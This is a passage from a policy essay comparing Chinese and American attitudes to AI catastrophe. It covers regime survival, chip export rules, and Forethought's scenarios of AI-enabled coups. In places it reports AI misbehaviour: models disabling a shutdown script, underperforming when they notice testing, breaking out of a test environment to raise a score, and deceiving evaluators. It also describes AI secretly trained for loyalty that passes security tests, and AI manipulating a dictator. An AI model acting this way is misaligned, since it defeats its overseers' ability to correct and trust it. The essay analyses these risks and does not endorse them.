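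A Deccan Herald review of Harari's book *Nexus* describes the further danger that a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible might sometimes act against the ruler as well. If he told it to remove disloyal officials, for instance, it might misjudge the ones protecting him.

### A worked ranking

A ruler and someone who measures harm by lives lost could agree on every probability and still fear different things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ruler gives any loss of power a value of 1, the worst possible outcome, whether a crowd throws him out or an AI kills everyone. He also reduces the weight of a loss by 10% for each year before it arrives.

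The other person counts only deaths. Assume a revolution would kill 100,000 people, a coup would kill 1,000, and an AI that escaped control would kill all 8 billion people.

| Danger | Chance | Years away | Ruler's expected loss | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest stirred up with AI topples the party | 2% | 2 | 0.0162 | 2,000 |
| A rival uses AI to seize power | 1% | 2 | 0.0081 | 10 |
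| AI escapes control and kills everyone | 0.1% | 10 | 0.0003 | 8 million |

The ruler's loss from unrest is 0.02 × 0.9², or 0.0162. His loss from extinction is 0.001 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0003, so he worries about unrest more than 40 times as much. The person who counts lives expects 4,000 times as many deaths from extinction as from unrest. Extinction would still be the larger loss if that person applied the ruler's yearly discount.

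Suppose the ruler's scientists persuade him that the chance of losing control is higher. At about 4.6%, extinction matters as much to him as unrest. At 10%, the figure Evan Hubinger gave for the next decade, it matters more than twice as much. If the scientists also persuade him that the danger is two years away instead of ten, extinction and unrest matter equally at 2%. The person who counts lives would put extinction first even if its chance were one in a million.

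The ruler's calm therefore depends on his beliefs about probability and timing, and new evidence could end it quickly. The table also leaves out a reason for him to be afraid. If an AI took over the government without killing anyone, he would still lose everything he values, so he should worry about any AI takeover, not only a deadly one.

Even at a 10% chance of extinction, the ruler might not slow down, because acting alone would remove little of the risk. If it removed a twentieth of the risk, he would gain about 0.0017. But if the slowdown put people out of work and raised the chance of a revolution in two years by half a percentage point, he would lose about 0.004, more than twice as much.

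No real leader is this simple. Xi may care a great deal about Chinese lives or about the country's future after his death, and either concern would make preventing extinction a higher priority for him. A party that expects to rule for generations should also discount the future less than an ageing leader would.

### Why a controlling party might be more afraid

Harari gives the clearest published version of the opposite conclusion. "If I'm a human dictator, I should be terrified by AI," he says in the same interview. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens. He argues that a dictator who adopts very capable AI is taking on a subordinate that will be far more powerful than he is and that he cannot control.

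Such an AI could take over a dictatorship without defeating an army. When one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the country, and Harari thinks suspicious autocrats are easy to manipulate. In a democracy, the AI would have to influence many courts, companies and local governments that make their own decisions. In Svolik's terms, the AI would become a member of the dictator's ruling coalition, but he could not keep it loyal in his usual ways, by threatening it with prison or offering it a ministry.

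Elon Musk said he warned senior Chinese officials during a visit at the end of May 2023 that a digital superintelligence could usurp the party's power, according to the South China Morning Post. He thought the warning had an effect. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said, according to Futurism's *Wake Up Sheeple*.

Newsio (2024) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, later retold Musk's story and concluded that China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence. That does not quite follow, because a frightened government might still build such a system and try to confine it. South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* suggested that a totalitarian government would be more likely than a company like Google to keep a superintelligence "locked up" for fear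 of losing control, but also questioned whether something so intelligent could be kept in.

Musk's story is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because we have only his impression of how they reacted. Xi demanded human control of AI that October, but in words that official advisers had already used.

A larger gap in Harari's argument is that he explains why a dictator should be afraid but doesn't show that any dictator is. His own account of dictatorship suggests why the fear might come too late. If subordinates hide bad news and nobody corrects the centre's mistakes, the ruler may be among the last to hear that his AI is misbehaving, and could feel safer than an elected president while being in more danger.

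### Both arguments against the record

The argument for calm fits China's binding rules, which mainly cover what chatbots tell the public. It also fits the tests in which Chinese models refused many requests to organise people, even in support of the government. Party rule is at risk whenever large numbers of people can act together, whatever their demands. Chinese authorities recently reported that a three-month campaign had removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

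Channing Lee reaches a similar view of Chinese developers in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Lee argues that the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed, whereas Americans debate safety versus speed. A Chinese company usually has more to fear from a politically sensitive answer, which could put its business at risk now, than from a model that crosses some future threshold.

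The argument for calm explains other parts of the same record less well. According to the excerpt on Slashdot, the authorities added AI to the national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Xi has spoken of preventing loss of control, and Qiushi has warned of a threat to human survival. If the party cared only about crowds and foreign enemies, it would have less need for such plans and warnings.

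Harari's argument can explain these statements if "human control" means what it appears to mean. Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind. Xi may mean the party's, but his worry would still be real. A system that escapes its engineers' control has also escaped the party's, so a leader could fear both for humanity and for his own position.

China's conduct fits Harari's argument poorly. According to Lee, the government wants adoption of AI agents and the latest smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A ruler terrified of AI subordinates would be unlikely to set targets for adopting them. Xi has also promoted open-source AI abroad, although nobody can withdraw a model's parameters after release. An uncontrollable AI would be most alarming in the armed forces, yet Lee finds little sign in public Chinese military doctrine of anyone arguing for restraint.

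Even *Qiushi*'s warning did not lead to an urgent proposal. A companion piece on solutions, published on its website the same day as the digest about human survival, called for red lines and human control, but also for room for companies to experiment. It advised governments to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. This is reasonable diplomacy, but it would be strange for someone who expected a catastrophe soon to start there.

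The record makes more sense if the leaders consider loss of control possible but remote. In the worked example, a ruler who put the chance at 1% in ten years would endorse warnings and emergency plans, which take little effort, and would still devote most of his effort to unrest. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If officials share that view, Harari's superhuman courtier will seem like science fiction to them.

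A desire to protect one-party rule is a good explanation for China's content rules and for Chen's emphasis on subversion, but it is not needed to explain why China won't slow down. President Trump leads an elected government, faces a free press and cannot censor chatbots as Beijing does, yet he also rejected the calls to slow down.

### What would refute the theory

The regime-survival theory risks explaining nothing because it can account for both calm and alarm. A defender could cite Xi's fear of crowds if he ignores runaway AI, or his fear of powerful subordinates if he tries to stop it. To test the theory, we would need to know what the leaders believe about the danger before looking at what they do about it.

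Suppose a reliable record of a Politburo meeting showed that its members put the chance of losing control of AI within two years at 10%, far above the chance of a revolution. Leaders concerned with the regime's survival should then make this danger their top priority and restrict the laboratories where it might begin. If they understood the estimate and still gave more attention to deepfakes, the regime-survival theory would be wrong about how they decide what to fear.

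Such a record is unlikely to appear, but a serious accident in China with a Chinese AI agent could serve as a substitute. The theory implies that officials would then start checking what companies do with their models before release, which the 2023 measures exempt. Keeping that exemption after several such accidents would count against the theory, but deleting news of them would not, since that also protects the party.

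Spending money on AI safety proves little about the party's motives. Almost any disaster can embarrass a government, so a party that cared only about power would also want to prevent one. If the party willingly risked its own power to save lives, that would be stronger evidence that it cares about more than its survival. For example, it could let independent journalists and campaigners investigate AI accidents and publish what they found. That would probably make AI safer, but it would also strengthen the kind of organised criticism that the party has spent years suppressing.

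Researchers could also test this explanation in other countries. If regime survival explains China's priorities, other one-party states should also put political content ahead of loss of control in their AI rules, while democracies with similar incomes and AI industries should not. If the two groups' rules looked alike, China's priorities would more likely be due to something particular to China.

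## Other explanations: the race, development, ideology and who gets heard

Fear of losing power is only one possible reason for calm in Beijing. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, lower incomes, an official philosophy that treats machines as tools, and little room for employees to voice their fears in public. The contrast may also arise because American AI companies profit from sounding frightened, or it may be a mistake to compare a government with an industry. Each of these six explanations fits some of the evidence, so testing them requires finding predictions that the others don't make.

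### Catching up with fewer chips

A country that is behind in AI may fear that a slowdown would prolong its disadvantage. In January 2026 Matt Sheehan estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months, according to PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the lag at six months. If the lag were nine months and every developer halved its speed, the best Chinese laboratory would need 18 months to reach today's American level, and the Americans would keep each advantage for twice as long.

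Whoever leads the race can also give up some of that lead to work on alignment, an option that a laboratory nine months behind doesn't have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work.

Chinese writers make the best case for this explanation. Those who answered Amodei in September argued that an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. Yang Jianlei, a professor of computing at Beihang University in Beijing, had described China's underlying weakness in June in *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), a sister magazine of *Qiushi*, whose website also carries the essay. He admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign technology giants dominate the main software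 frameworks. He writes that China often finds itself in the awkward position of having to catch up when one generation of technology replaces another. He hopes that foreign restrictions will push Chinese engineers to find a cheaper route than piling up computing power.

The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits this way, according to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered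 in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Norway. A supplier that knows this needs a licence to sell the chips to the Norwegian data centre. It would still need one if the chips were split between two sites that share their work, because linked sites count as one. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that chips sent there will reach users it wants to keep them from. Qualifying American-owned users are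 exempt from these added requirements.

The rule probably made Amodei's September proposals look worse in Beijing. He had asked for a slowdown, which might have helped China, and for limits on China's remote access to chips, which would hurt it. Two months later, Washington had imposed the limits and rejected the slowdown.

The United States and China both give the race as their reason to keep going, which suggests that rivalry matters more than who is ahead. If China's position explained its attitude, Beijing should become readier to slow down as Chinese companies catch up or obtain more chips, and Washington should be readier already because it is ahead. The prediction fails for Washington, where Trump postponed a planned order on frontier AI in May because he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein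 in AI* (2026) reported.

The Chinese half of this explanation is hard to test. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has also loosened its chip limits several times, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 into China under certain conditions. Beijing still rejected a slowdown in September, but a partial concession that Washington could withdraw would hardly have made it feel secure. In any case, being behind can explain why China won't slow down, but it gives the leadership no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely or to rank forged videos above runaway agents.

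### Growth through wide use

Chinese leaders may worry less about superintelligence because they are not trying to build it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, is the best-known advocate of this view. In an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They write that most of the country's influential policy advisers think current methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a huge state project to build it. By contrast, an American congressional commission recommended such a project in 2024 and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

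On this account, China's leaders want an economy that depends less on cheap exports. Their main instrument is the AI Plus programme (人工智能+), which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Other policies aim to supply companies of all sizes with data and computing power. In the current five-year plan, the leaders promise to deepen and expand the programme. The examples in Yang's essay range from electric cars, advanced machinery and humanoid robots to health care, schools and care for the elderly. He warns against "large-model worship" and prefers small, specialised models that produce more useful work from the same resources. A hospital that installs one risks wrong diagnoses and leaked records, which regulators already know how to deal with.

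China's income level helps explain this choice. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School notes that around 300 million Chinese people live on less than $8.30 a day and that output per person is roughly a sixth of the American figure. Economies at this level have often stopped catching up with richer ones. A leader who fears the same for China will see any delay to useful AI as a serious setback, so *C*, the earlier calculation's term for the loss from slowing down, is higher than it would be in a rich country.

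Bequelin also sees the difference in the language. The Chinese word for "general" in artificial general intelligence, *tongyong* (通用), suggests to him something in wide use, whereas the English term sounds more ambitious. This is weak evidence, given that Tang Jie of Z.ai defines AGI in very sweeping terms, as the combined intelligence of all humanity.

If the development explanation is right, the state should direct its targets and money towards adoption, and Chinese developers should show little interest in AI that improves itself. The state's behaviour fits, since it has set targets for how widely people use AI agents but none for superintelligence. But developers are no longer behaving as expected, as Tang's July letter on "fully self-training" AI showed. CSET also objects to American commentators who praise China for concentrating on practical uses. It agrees that China is spreading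 AI through society faster than the United States, but denies that China has given up its more ambitious work.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before Tang's letter, and their argument still holds if it applies only to the state. Z.ai can pursue AGI while ministries count the factories that use agents. But the leadership's calm would then depend on a forecast that one of the country's leading companies is trying to prove wrong. A successful demonstration in Beijing could change the leaders' minds within weeks. If the government gave a self-improvement project its own state computing power, the development explanation would no longer fit the leadership either.

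A government can put development first and still take safety seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think Chinese officials treat governance and growth as complementary, and they find strong interest in cooperating on risks. Their argument therefore explains why the leaders may think a catastrophe is remote, without implying that they are reckless.

### A tool without a will

Marxist philosophy could also make Chinese officials calmer about AI. Marx treated machines as products of human labour and measured an economy's development partly by its tools. If AI is one more tool, it has no will of its own, and the political problem is who owns it and what they use it for.

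Yang argues in *Red Flag Manuscript* that AI is ultimately a new kind of production tool, not a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful "black box". He says it imitates intelligent behaviour by finding patterns in data and predicting probabilities, but has no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility. He blames the panic about machines replacing humans on ignorance of how the technology works, and warns that such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgements.

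Yang is an engineer, but the boldest statement comes from a party theorist. Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published an article on AI in the journal *Marxist Philosophy* in 2026. In *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, as translated in Cowhig (2026), Wang accepts that AI can greatly surpass human thought and replace it in more and more activities. But he concludes that humanity can create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

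That conclusion does not follow. People have often made things they could not control. In 1988 an American student released a program that had no consciousness, yet it spread across the early internet much faster than he intended. Yang himself writes that machines are changing from tools that passively carry out orders into "actively collaborating" agents that can perceive and decide. Such an agent can misuse a password whether or not it is conscious.

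Ideology does not seem to be the main cause of the calm. If it were, people trained in theory should be calmer than engineers, and party publications should deny that AI could develop its own goals, but neither prediction holds up well. In the same feature as Yang's essay, Wang Xiaowei, who writes about technology and ethics, is more troubled than the computing professor. He thinks AI is changing the basic human situation, and that people are already using new systems deeply before anyone has properly examined the risks. He draws on Marx to argue that capital must not use machines to dominate people. His examples are dependence on chatbots for company and the loss of skills and jobs, not runaway AI, but he shows that Marxism can give people plenty of reasons to fear machines.

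The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2024 framework and *Qiushi*'s November article both raised the possibility of AI with aims of its own. *Qiushi* is the party's theoretical journal, and its editors should know party doctrine, so the article's publication suggests that doctrine doesn't rule out the idea.

Some Americans with no interest in Marx reach the same conclusion as Yang. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Washington in July not to fall for "science fiction" about AI, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Ideology may therefore shape how Chinese officials express their confidence without causing it.

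The party's claim to lead everything might also make officials reluctant to voice fears about AI, even if they felt them. Bequelin argues that because the party stands above society, it is responsible for what AI does to society. An official who said that nobody could control a technology would be admitting that the party could not.

### Private alarm and official channels

Chinese engineers and officials might be as worried as Amodei without outsiders knowing it. In the United States, people who feared advanced AI helped found the companies that build it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. A worried engineer at either company has colleagues who share the worry and a boss who writes essays about it, and if the engineer resigns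 over it, reporters will cover the resignation.

Bequelin's essay explains why people in China might voice fears of runaway AI differently, though it does not discuss those fears itself. The party has long allowed intellectuals to influence policy through internal channels. Chinese people distinguish between those "within the system" (体制内), such as officials and party members, and those "outside the system" (体制外), such as entrepreneurs. Business leaders depend on officials for licences, credit and clear rules, and fame does not protect them. In 2020 the authorities suspended the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of the technology company Alibaba. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, then spent about five years largely out of public view. A Chinese engineer who thought her company's new model was dangerous would be wiser to tell an official than a journalist.

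If this explains the contrast, there should be more alarm in private Chinese documents than in public ones, and the government should take precautions that nobody has publicly campaigned for. The second prediction has some support, since the authorities added AI to the national emergency plan even though China has no public movement that could have pressed them to do so. The first is almost impossible to check because the party does not publish internal reports or the lectures that scientists give to the Politburo.

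This explanation can make silence look like proof of hidden fear, but a country where nobody was worried would also be quiet. Chinese scientists have also spoken out. *People's Daily* printed Zeng Yi's plea to slow down, so a senior scientist who shared his fears could probably have found a way to say so. The explanation is more convincing for company employees. Jacob Coxon had no obvious Chinese counterpart in September, and someone in his position at a Chinese laboratory would have taken a much greater risk by speaking out.

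American alarm may get more attention for similar reasons. The people who issue the warnings run or work for world-famous companies, while the surveys suggest that most AI researchers elsewhere worry more about misuse and misinformation. Foreign audiences may therefore be comparing the most frightened American experts with the most careful Chinese ones.

### Alarm as advertising

Some critics think Silicon Valley's alarm is what needs explaining, and they regard it as a sales pitch. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI arms race turns developers into strategic assets, justifies enormous investments such as the $500 billion Stargate project, and helps private companies shape policy to entrench their control. Safety rules can also entrench large companies. If every new model needed a $10 million audit, Anthropic could easily pay for it, but a start-up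 with $20 million in the bank might have to close.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms, for instance through automated weapons. Governments set up task forces on frontier AI while workplace surveillance laws go out of date, which companies that sell AI to employers might welcome.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accused the companies of a different selfish motive. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that after Amodei and Altman called for restraint, he told them to go ahead and "stop pretending" that they needed permission. In his view, they feared "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. This accusation doesn't fit well with the idea that the danger is mere advertising, because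 a company would fear such lawsuits only if its product might really help cause an attack.

Many people with no stake in the AI companies have given the same warning, whereas the theory of self-interest predicts that warnings will come mainly from people who profit from them and will stop when they harm those people's interests. In 2023 many leading experts signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Rendall and colleagues note that many of the signatories were independent of industry. Bengio is a university professor. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up Anthropic shares.

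Warning about AI has also had drawbacks for company leaders. NPR reports that Altman said he would delay OpenAI's public share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Amodei has been accused of turning the public against AI. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that the companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. If he meant his warnings as advertising, they did not work very well. But these drawbacks do not prove that the leaders are sincere. Altman may have had financial reasons to wait, and Anthropic went ahead with its own plans to sell shares.

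The companies' self-interest is easier to see when they talk about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe how American companies have cited the threat of losing to China when asking for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. These requests would save them money, whereas warning about extinction tends to lead to more government scrutiny. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats, though they accept that some of the people involved believe what they say.

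People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Nvidia is a major supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Huang has as good a commercial reason to call the fear science fiction as Amodei has to take it seriously, so looking at who profits from the warnings doesn't settle whether they are right.

The theory also can't explain calm in China. Z.ai and its rivals need investors and customers as much as OpenAI does. If frightening people sold AI, some Chinese companies should be advertising how dangerous their models are. They mostly advertise usefulness or ambition, perhaps because a regulator might believe an advertisement that called a model dangerous.

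### One government against another

Comparing China's leaders with the US government rather than Silicon Valley may remove much of the contrast. Any government has to think about jobs, growth and foreign rivals, while an engineer at OpenAI can focus on one model. If this difference in roles explains the gap, the US government's views should be closer to the Chinese government's than to Silicon Valley's. Rendall and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence, while the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment.

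Trump's response in September supports the prediction. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". US House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". The companies were asking the government for rules, but NPR reports that Johnson wanted them to take the lead in making AI safer.

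Rivalry also came first under President Joe Biden, who took AI safety more seriously in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites two Axios journalists who spoke privately with his senior officials. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the journalists concluded that the officials weighed every risk by whether it would let China get ahead.

The Trump administration acted less relaxed about AI in 2026 than it sounded. Fortune reported that in April the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then head of the central bank, called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chiefs to warn them about Claude Mythos's hacking abilities. *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reports that by mid-May the rhetoric of Trump and the people around him had begun to shift away from opposing all regulation. Trump postponed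 the planned order on 21 May but signed one by early June.

The June order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) criticised the order for creating the framework of a workable system without making it compulsory. Within days, however, the government used other means to compel a company. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to seek approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

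The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Axios (2026) described as treatment Washington usually reserves for foreign adversaries. When asked whether he saw the company as a threat to national security, Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

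These are strong measures for a president who says the fears are exaggerated. China's regulators can hold back a chatbot over its political answers, but they have not publicly forced a Chinese company to withdraw a model because of its hacking ability. Washington might seem more alarmed than Beijing if we judged the two governments only by what they did to their own companies in 2026.

The American measures mostly target foreigners or criminals who misuse models. Bessent and Powell warned the banks about cyberattacks, the Commerce Department restricted access by foreign nationals, and the November chip rule keeps computing power away from Chinese companies. These measures would do little to stop a system that acted against its makers' wishes, because checking the nationality of an agent's users does not prevent the agent from escaping. Chen Yixin's list of six risks also emphasizes what an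 adversary might do with AI.

The two leaders do speak differently, and Xi sounds more concerned about loss of control. The mismatch in comparing a government with an industry can therefore explain most of the difference between China's leaders and Silicon Valley, but it doesn't explain why American companies discuss catastrophic risk far more openly than Chinese ones do.

### Predictions and results

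Several of these explanations can be true together because they account for different parts of the contrast. Rivalry and the need for growth help explain China's refusal to slow down, while the limits on who can speak affect how much alarm outsiders detect.

| Explanation | What it could explain | Distinctive prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is behind in the race | Refusal to slow down | Willingness to slow down rises with a country's position | Fails for the United States; barely tested for China |
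| Development comes first | Low expectation of catastrophe; refusal to slow down | State targets favour adoption, and developers ignore self-improving AI | Holds for the state; fails for Z.ai |
| Marxist ideology | Confidence that people can control AI | Theorists are calmer than engineers, and party texts deny that AI can have its own goals | Mostly fails |
| Who gets heard | Less visible alarm | Private warnings are stronger than public ones | Plausible for company staff; nearly impossible to check for leaders |
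| Company incentives | Loud alarm in Silicon Valley | People without a stake stay quiet, and warnings stop when they cost money | Mostly fails for extinction; fits lobbying about China better |
| Government compared with industry | The apparent gap between Beijing and San Francisco | Washington resembles Beijing | Largely holds, though Xi speaks of human control more than Trump does |

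## What each side's list of dangers leaves out

Chen Yixin's six risks and the American laboratories' warnings differ on who could do the harm, what needs protecting, how soon the danger will arrive and who should be in control. Both lists also have gaps. The differences matter in Washington, where politicians often cite China as a reason not to slow down.

### Two threat models side by side

| Question | Chen's six risks | American laboratories' warnings and frameworks |
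|---|---|---|
| Who could do the harm? | Mostly hostile people and foreign states, using AI as a tool | Criminals and terrorists, but also the AI itself |
| What needs protecting? | Party rule, secrets, infrastructure, technological independence, social order | Human lives, and people's ability to correct AI |
| Over what period? | Mostly now | From the next few months to about a decade |
| Who should hold the controls? | The party and the state | Developers, with checks by outside evaluators and democratic governments |
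| What gets little or no attention? | The party's use of AI against citizens, and AI that acts on its own | A seizure of power by the people who hold the controls |

Chen wrote mainly about the present, while Amodei and Pachocki were forecasting what more capable systems might do. In the text that JRJ reproduced, Chen noted that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and that these products processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. He described political rumours and data leaks as already happening.

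The laboratories worry about people misusing AI as well as about AI acting on its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 separates misuse, in which "threat actors" cause harm with a model's abilities, from misalignment, in which AI agents become difficult to control. A foreign hacker with a stolen model would fit both Chen's list and Google's.

Some Chinese officials also treat the AI itself as a possible adversary. The day after Chen's essay appeared, the CAC released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, a national standards committee. The framework warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, gain unauthorized permissions, deceive its evaluators or refuse a user's instructions. It cites reports of a model that disabled its shutdown script, and of another that deliberately did worse when it noticed it was being tested. It also describes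 a model that broke out of its test environment and into real systems to improve its score, which matches the Hugging Face attack.

The framework is guidance, not law (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). But Beijing published both Chen's threat model and one much closer to Amodei's within two days, so the table compares a minister with an industry and does not describe everything the Chinese state fears.

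### The party's own use of AI

Chen did not count the party's use of AI against citizens as a danger. The government's AI Plus programme, as Cowhig summarises it, promotes AI for public safety, law enforcement and the governance of cyberspace. A system that helps police find the organiser of a petition would count as a success under the programme, though the organiser might consider it a danger.

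Chen came closest to the subject when he wrote about personal data and automated decisions, but he did not name the state as a possible offender. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, wrote in *People's Daily* (2026) about algorithms in public administration and the courts. She wanted people to keep the final say because models are opaque, learn from biased data and make things up. Those are good reasons to fear that officials will make mistakes with AI, but they don't cover an official who uses an accurate system to silence a critic.

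Academic writing can make the omission easier to see. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, study how AI affects political security. They count it as a risk that AI might distance some users from mainstream ideology or weaken the public's identification with the political system. They also recommend using AI to strengthen political security. On this view, closer state monitoring of citizens is part of the remedy for their loss of faith in the system.

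China's rules on algorithms give people some protection from companies but not from the police. The state has regulated recommendation systems since 2022, restricted price discrimination and given delivery workers some protection, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcast episode about a visit in July 2026.

Martin notes that Chen also did not discuss AI in China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting. Earlier in 2026, Martin's news service reported on leaked documents that appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. This omission is normal for an intelligence chief, and an American one would probably make it too, but it means Chen's list is not a neutral account of who might misuse AI.

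### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Much Western work on superintelligence left out a different danger, a takeover by the humans who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a common "all or nothing" view, in which people either fail to align AI and permanently lose power to it, or succeed and use it to solve their other problems. Someone who holds this view has little reason to ask who owns the aligned system, as long as the owner seems responsible. The paper rejects the view and treats a human takeover as a danger of its own.

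*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how such a takeover could happen. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall and workers can strike, so anyone who wants to seize power has to win many of them over. If AI can do their jobs, a plotter no longer needs them. The paper describes three ways to exploit this.

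A head of state could openly demand loyal machines. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and he insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

The head of an AI company might also make its systems secretly loyal to him. He could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Eventually an army might buy robots that passed its security tests and later staged a coup. No human employee would need to know about the loyalty, so there might be nobody to warn the public.

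Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as a brain. With that many expert workers, a small group could design weapons, plan a political campaign or hack the army's robots. The group might not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

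Solving alignment would not prevent an AI-enabled coup. It could even help the plotter, who needs AI that reliably does what he wants. If he unknowingly used a misaligned system, the coup might succeed and the AI might then overthrow him. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, adds that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with power and could not easily use people to check it.

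This mechanism is a forecast that requires AI far more capable than anything available when the paper appeared in April 2025. Two of the three routes also require governments or armies to give that AI important jobs. The danger is greatest if one company is far ahead, so strong competitors offer some protection, but they do not remove the problem. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking ability spreads, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country at a critical moment.

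The argument also applies to China, and Xi's colleagues have more reason to worry about it than most American politicians do. Svolik's theory of dictatorship relies on allies who can threaten to desert the ruler, but that threat would be empty if he had loyal machines to replace them. Forethought proposes audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but it designed these remedies for democracies. In China the party commands the army and oversees the courts and regulators, so the party would be auditing itself.

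The paper also raises a problem for reliably obedient AI, a goal that many safety researchers share. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese researchers mostly favour AI that follows clear rules and complies reliably over AI with a good character of its own. A compliant system is easier to correct, but its safety depends on who gives the orders. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies could help, because they could look for secret loyalties as well as runaway agents.

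### Does China's calm make American restraint pointless?

American politicians often argue that being careful with AI would put the United States at a disadvantage because China won't be careful. The Cognitive Revolution calls this the "but China" argument and reckons that it ends about half of American disputes over AI policy. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump sees leadership in AI as central to the competition between the two countries. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but also stressed staying ahead of China.

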